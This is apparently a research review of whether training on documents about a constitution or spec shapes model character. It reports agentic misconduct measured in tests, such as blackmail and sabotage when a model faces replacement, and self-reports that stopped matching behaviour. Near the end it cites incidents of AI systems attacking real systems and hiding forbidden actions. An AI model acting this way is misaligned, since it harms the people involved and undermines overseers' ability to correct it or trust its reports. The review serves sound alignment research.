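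After the document training, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. Adding conversations with answers in line with the constitution did not remove the difference, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. The two questions should have the same answer, so this is a failure of coherence of the kind that self-consistency training is meant to fix. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. It also means that a model's account of Claude's values doesn't reliably predict what it will say about its own.

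### The same examples with different reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) tested more directly whether documents can change what a model learns from examples. A model spec, such as Anthropic's constitution, describes how a model is meant to behave. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model trains on many machine-written documents that discuss the spec. It then trains on conversations that show the intended behavior.

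Their simplest experiment used conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences fit either someone who values affordable things or someone who favors American things. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by attachment to America. They then trained both copies on the same conversations.

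The two copies generalized differently. The first preferred more affordable items in fields such as art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

In the toy model of weighted policies, midtraining can change the starting weights, which decide between policies that fit the examples equally well. The same should apply to honesty. A model that learns to admit mistakes on trivia could be learning to be candid or just to apologize when a user asks a follow-up question. Documents that explain why candor matters might make the model more likely to learn candor, but nobody in this study tested this.

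The team then used a spec about self-preservation, including how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. In the test, models again acted as a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced. Training on the documents and then on simple conversations cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations, with written reasoning about the spec, left it at 48% and 14%. Training only on the documents also left misconduct well above the level reached with both.

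The advantage may disappear with more training. After training on up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misconduct with or without the documents. This suggests that the documents mainly reduce the number of examples needed, though a harder test might reveal a difference.

Another experiment compared three specs with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind each one, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% with the bare rules to 2% with explanations and 12% with subrules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and 2% with subrules.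 The result gives some support to teaching principles, but it also shows that more detailed rules can help a model in situations that the training conversations did not cover.

### OpenAI's result and how the designs differ

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a mostly negative result. It built on *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which found that training on more documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

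OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of these documents, about 340 million tokens. The documents included papers, news articles, lectures and science fiction in which an AI chooses the right action. OpenAI trained a second copy on similar documents in which the AI chooses badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. It then trained all three to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and related questions.

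On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. In more realistic chat tests, the two models trained on documents mostly had similar scores. On agentic tests, such as programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

This seems to contradict the results from Anthropic, but the experiments differed in several ways.

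| | Kutasov and colleagues | Li, Wichers and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | Discussions of a spec | Scenarios in which an AI chooses well |
| Tokens | up to about 350 million | 41 million | 340 million |
| Later training | General chat and agent data with a little safety data | Conversations that follow the spec | Mathematics, coding and related questions, with no safety data |
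| Comparison | No documents | No documents | No documents, or documents about bad AIs |
| Agentic misconduct | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | Fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% | No significant difference on average |

The amount of text can't explain the disagreement, because OpenAI used far more than Li, Wichers and colleagues did, and about as much as Kutasov and colleagues. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI avoided the worse action, so a lack of reasons probably can't explain the disagreement either.

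The later training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. In model spec midtraining, the documents worked well only when combined with examples of good conduct. A model trained on documents about good AIs and then only on mathematics and coding gets no such examples. The documents' subjects also differed. Anthropic's described one named character in detail, while OpenAI's were about many AIs and so applied less clearly to the model being trained. This difference in subject can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct with stories about AIs other than Claude.

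The results also conflict less than they appear to. Blackmail is the only kind of misconduct that both companies tested, and the documents helped in both companies' tests. In OpenAI's test, a chat scenario, the model trained on documents about good AIs did better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, and both did better than the model trained on neither.

However, OpenAI's comparison with documents about badly behaved AIs raises a problem for Anthropic's interpretation. In the chat tests, the model trained on these documents always did at least as well as the model with no such documents, and on one test it beat the model trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model. Kutasov and colleagues report no run with documents about bad AIs, so some of the fall in blackmail could have the same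 cause. They say they don't know what makes the stories work, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

A third group's results lie between these. According to a summary from the University of Oxford, models that had read constitutional documents at this stage were less likely to blackmail and did better on some unfamiliar safety questions. These benefits were less durable under pressure or when values conflicted, the conditions that matter most for honesty.

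### When a few examples outweigh the documents

Real training data is never perfectly consistent, so it matters how easily contrary examples can undo what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter of rules based on fairness or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

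When the charter and the lowest price conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents had determined what the model did where the examples were ambiguous. When the team repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor the lowest price over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The large drop is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well. Only the 164 distinguished between the motives, and all of them favored the wrong one. In the earlier calculation about careful and malicious speakers, two distinguishing examples were enough to cancel odds of 99 to 1. The experiment shows that documents can be a weak defense when the examples that distinguish one motive from another favor the wrong one. It doesn't show that 2% of bad data always overturns a character.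 Scoring that rewards guessing and gives no credit for "I don't know" supplies examples that favor the wrong motive on a much larger scale.

The model's description of itself hardly changed. In conversation, the version that now usually chose the cheapest crew showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over profit about as often as the version that followed the charter. The model was not necessarily lying, since it may have had no access to what drove its choices. But its self-description was now false, and an auditor who relied on conversations would not have noticed.

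Learning some rules also did little to make the model follow others. In another version, the fine-tuning examples all favored the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Models with and without the documents learned those five equally well. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them, while Gemma 3 27B went from 26% to 37%. Some of the improvement came from documents that showed an AI following the two rules. When the team replaced these with documents that only described such behavior, the gains shrank.

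Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. A Gemma 4 model trained on charter documents and then given supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples followed the charter 34% more often than a control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8%. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

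Baines and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once, and choosing crews is much simpler than being honest. They also acknowledge that the companies may have better methods than the published ones. Still, critics of character training worry about a model that can recite a principle and says it endorses the principle, but acts against it.

### Dispositions in very small models

Few of these experiments tried to teach calibration and abstention. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) tried to teach similar dispositions, training small models (0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters) to check their own work, acknowledge uncertainty and accept correction. A chain of larger models wrote 1,085 training examples, each model adding traits such as rigor or self-criticism, and a small Qwen model learned to imitate them.

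Sadasivan rechecked two apparent gains from the training before publishing and found that neither was real. The model's score on a programming test had risen by 15.3 points, but the test had cut answers off too early, which hurt the original model more. With enough room to finish, the original model solved 36% of the problems and the trained one 28%. The score for handling uncertainty had risen by 33.9 points, but the judge had worked from different prompts for the two models. With identical prompts, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39.

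The trained model learned to sound careful, with phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told that its first answer was wrong, it found the right one only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training. A Gemma model trained in the same way on French cooking included fewer of the necessary facts in its answers, although the training examples had them right. Sadasivan explains that the style was easier to learn because it was the same in every example, while the content varied.

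Sadasivan's second attempt did not involve changing the Gemma model. The model stated its answers confidently about 91% of the time whether they were right or wrong, so Sadasivan trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer was correct. A program could then have added a hedge to the answers the classifier marked as doubtful. On the 100 answers used to develop the classifier, its AUC was 0.683 in cross-validation, which tests each answer with a classifier trained on the others. On answers to 193 new questions, the AUC was 0.516, hardly better than guessing.

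Nobody had trained the model, so this fall in AUC is a failure to read its confidence, not a failure of training. The new questions may also have been harder, since Gemma got only 28.5% of them right, compared with 58% of the first set. The imitation experiment is the relevant evidence about training dispositions, but it is limited to tiny models and about a thousand examples in a uniform style. Sadasivan suggests rewarding checkable outcomes instead. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards does this for stated confidence, and it produced gains on unfamiliar subjects in a 7-billion-parameter model.

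### A disposition with a right amount

Caution, like confidence, can be too high or too low. This makes risk aversion a useful comparison, because a model has to learn the right amount of it and not just a direction. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to value resources by the formula

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is an amount in dollars. Each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684. A certain payment of $38 gives the same value, so a model that follows the formula should accept a sure $40 over the coin flip. But it should turn down a sure $5 for a 75% chance of $600. The researchers are interested in this trait because a badly motivated but risk-averse AI might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling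 on a rebellion.

Researchers wrote short constitutions in the first person, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as a teacher, and a student model learned to respond the same way without the constitution. The training used open-ended decisions on many subjects. It never used the format of the main test, which was a menu of options with numerical probabilities. Other models were trained directly on that format.

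To see what had carried over, the team changed the format, for example by burying the decision in a longer task or replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely". On two Qwen models, the best of the twelve character-trained students made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on the menus. On two Gemma models, training on the menus worked as well as character training or better. Part of the difference on Qwen arose because the models trained on menus, when given no menu, often kept to their usual answer template and put the whole budget into the gamble.

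In all four models, describing the character's identity and values produced more of the desired choices than giving instructions about what to do in a given situation. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. This supports Anthropic's general approach, but one of the Gemma students was too cautious on every question designed to test for the right amount of caution. It had learned to be risk-averse but not how risk-averse to be, much as some models trained to abstain refuse too many questions they could answer.

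The training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which no constitution was meant to teach. Other traits, such as a desire for power, changed less or in no consistent direction. A preference for immediate rewards may go with a dislike of risk, since a distant reward is usually less certain. Whatever the cause, teaching a model a character can also give it traits that its developers did not specify.

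### Misconduct, honesty and calibration

Most of these tests measured misconduct, which doesn't always involve dishonesty. A blackmailer who threatens to reveal a real affair may not say anything false. Framing someone for a crime does require deception, but Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results for it with those for blackmail and sabotage. Some of the instructions they used to generate training responses were about honesty or admitting uncertainty, but they judged those instructions by how much misconduct fell. They did not report whether Claude's stated confidence became more accurate.

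OpenAI tested honesty more directly. It selected real ChatGPT conversations in which models tended to deceive the user, had each model write the next reply, and used another model to check the replying model's reasoning for deception. The models that had read about good and bad AIs scored about the same. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study reduced deception, but they targeted it directly. Dhoot and colleagues tested for "calibration", but they used the word to mean the right degree of risk aversion, not accurate confidence. Sadasivan's test of how models handle uncertainty came closest to measuring calibration or abstention, and the training did not improve the score.

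There is fair evidence that teaching principles reduces some kinds of misconduct in unfamiliar situations, but very little that it makes models more honest, and none here that it makes them better calibrated. The lack of evidence on calibration matters because a general improvement in character may not improve calibration. A model can't learn how often it is right from an explanation of why accurate confidence matters. It probably needs feedback on its answers to learn that.

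Training behaviors can also have wide effects. In a separate study of reinforcement learning, OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial behavior in one domain improved alignment in unrelated domains and made models harder to steer toward bad behavior. This fits poorly with the idea that only explanations generalize. OpenAI's negative result also concerned only one kind of document, so it does not cover every attempt to shape a model's character.

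People who train models disagree about how well this works in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. In December he judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His reasons for the team's new priorities include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

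This is an assessment and not an experiment, but it deserves weight because it comes from the company that has invested heavily in teaching character and published some of the best results for it. It is also compatible with those results, since a method can cut blackmail by more than two thirds in one set of scenarios and still leave many situations in which the model acts as if it had not been trained on the constitution.
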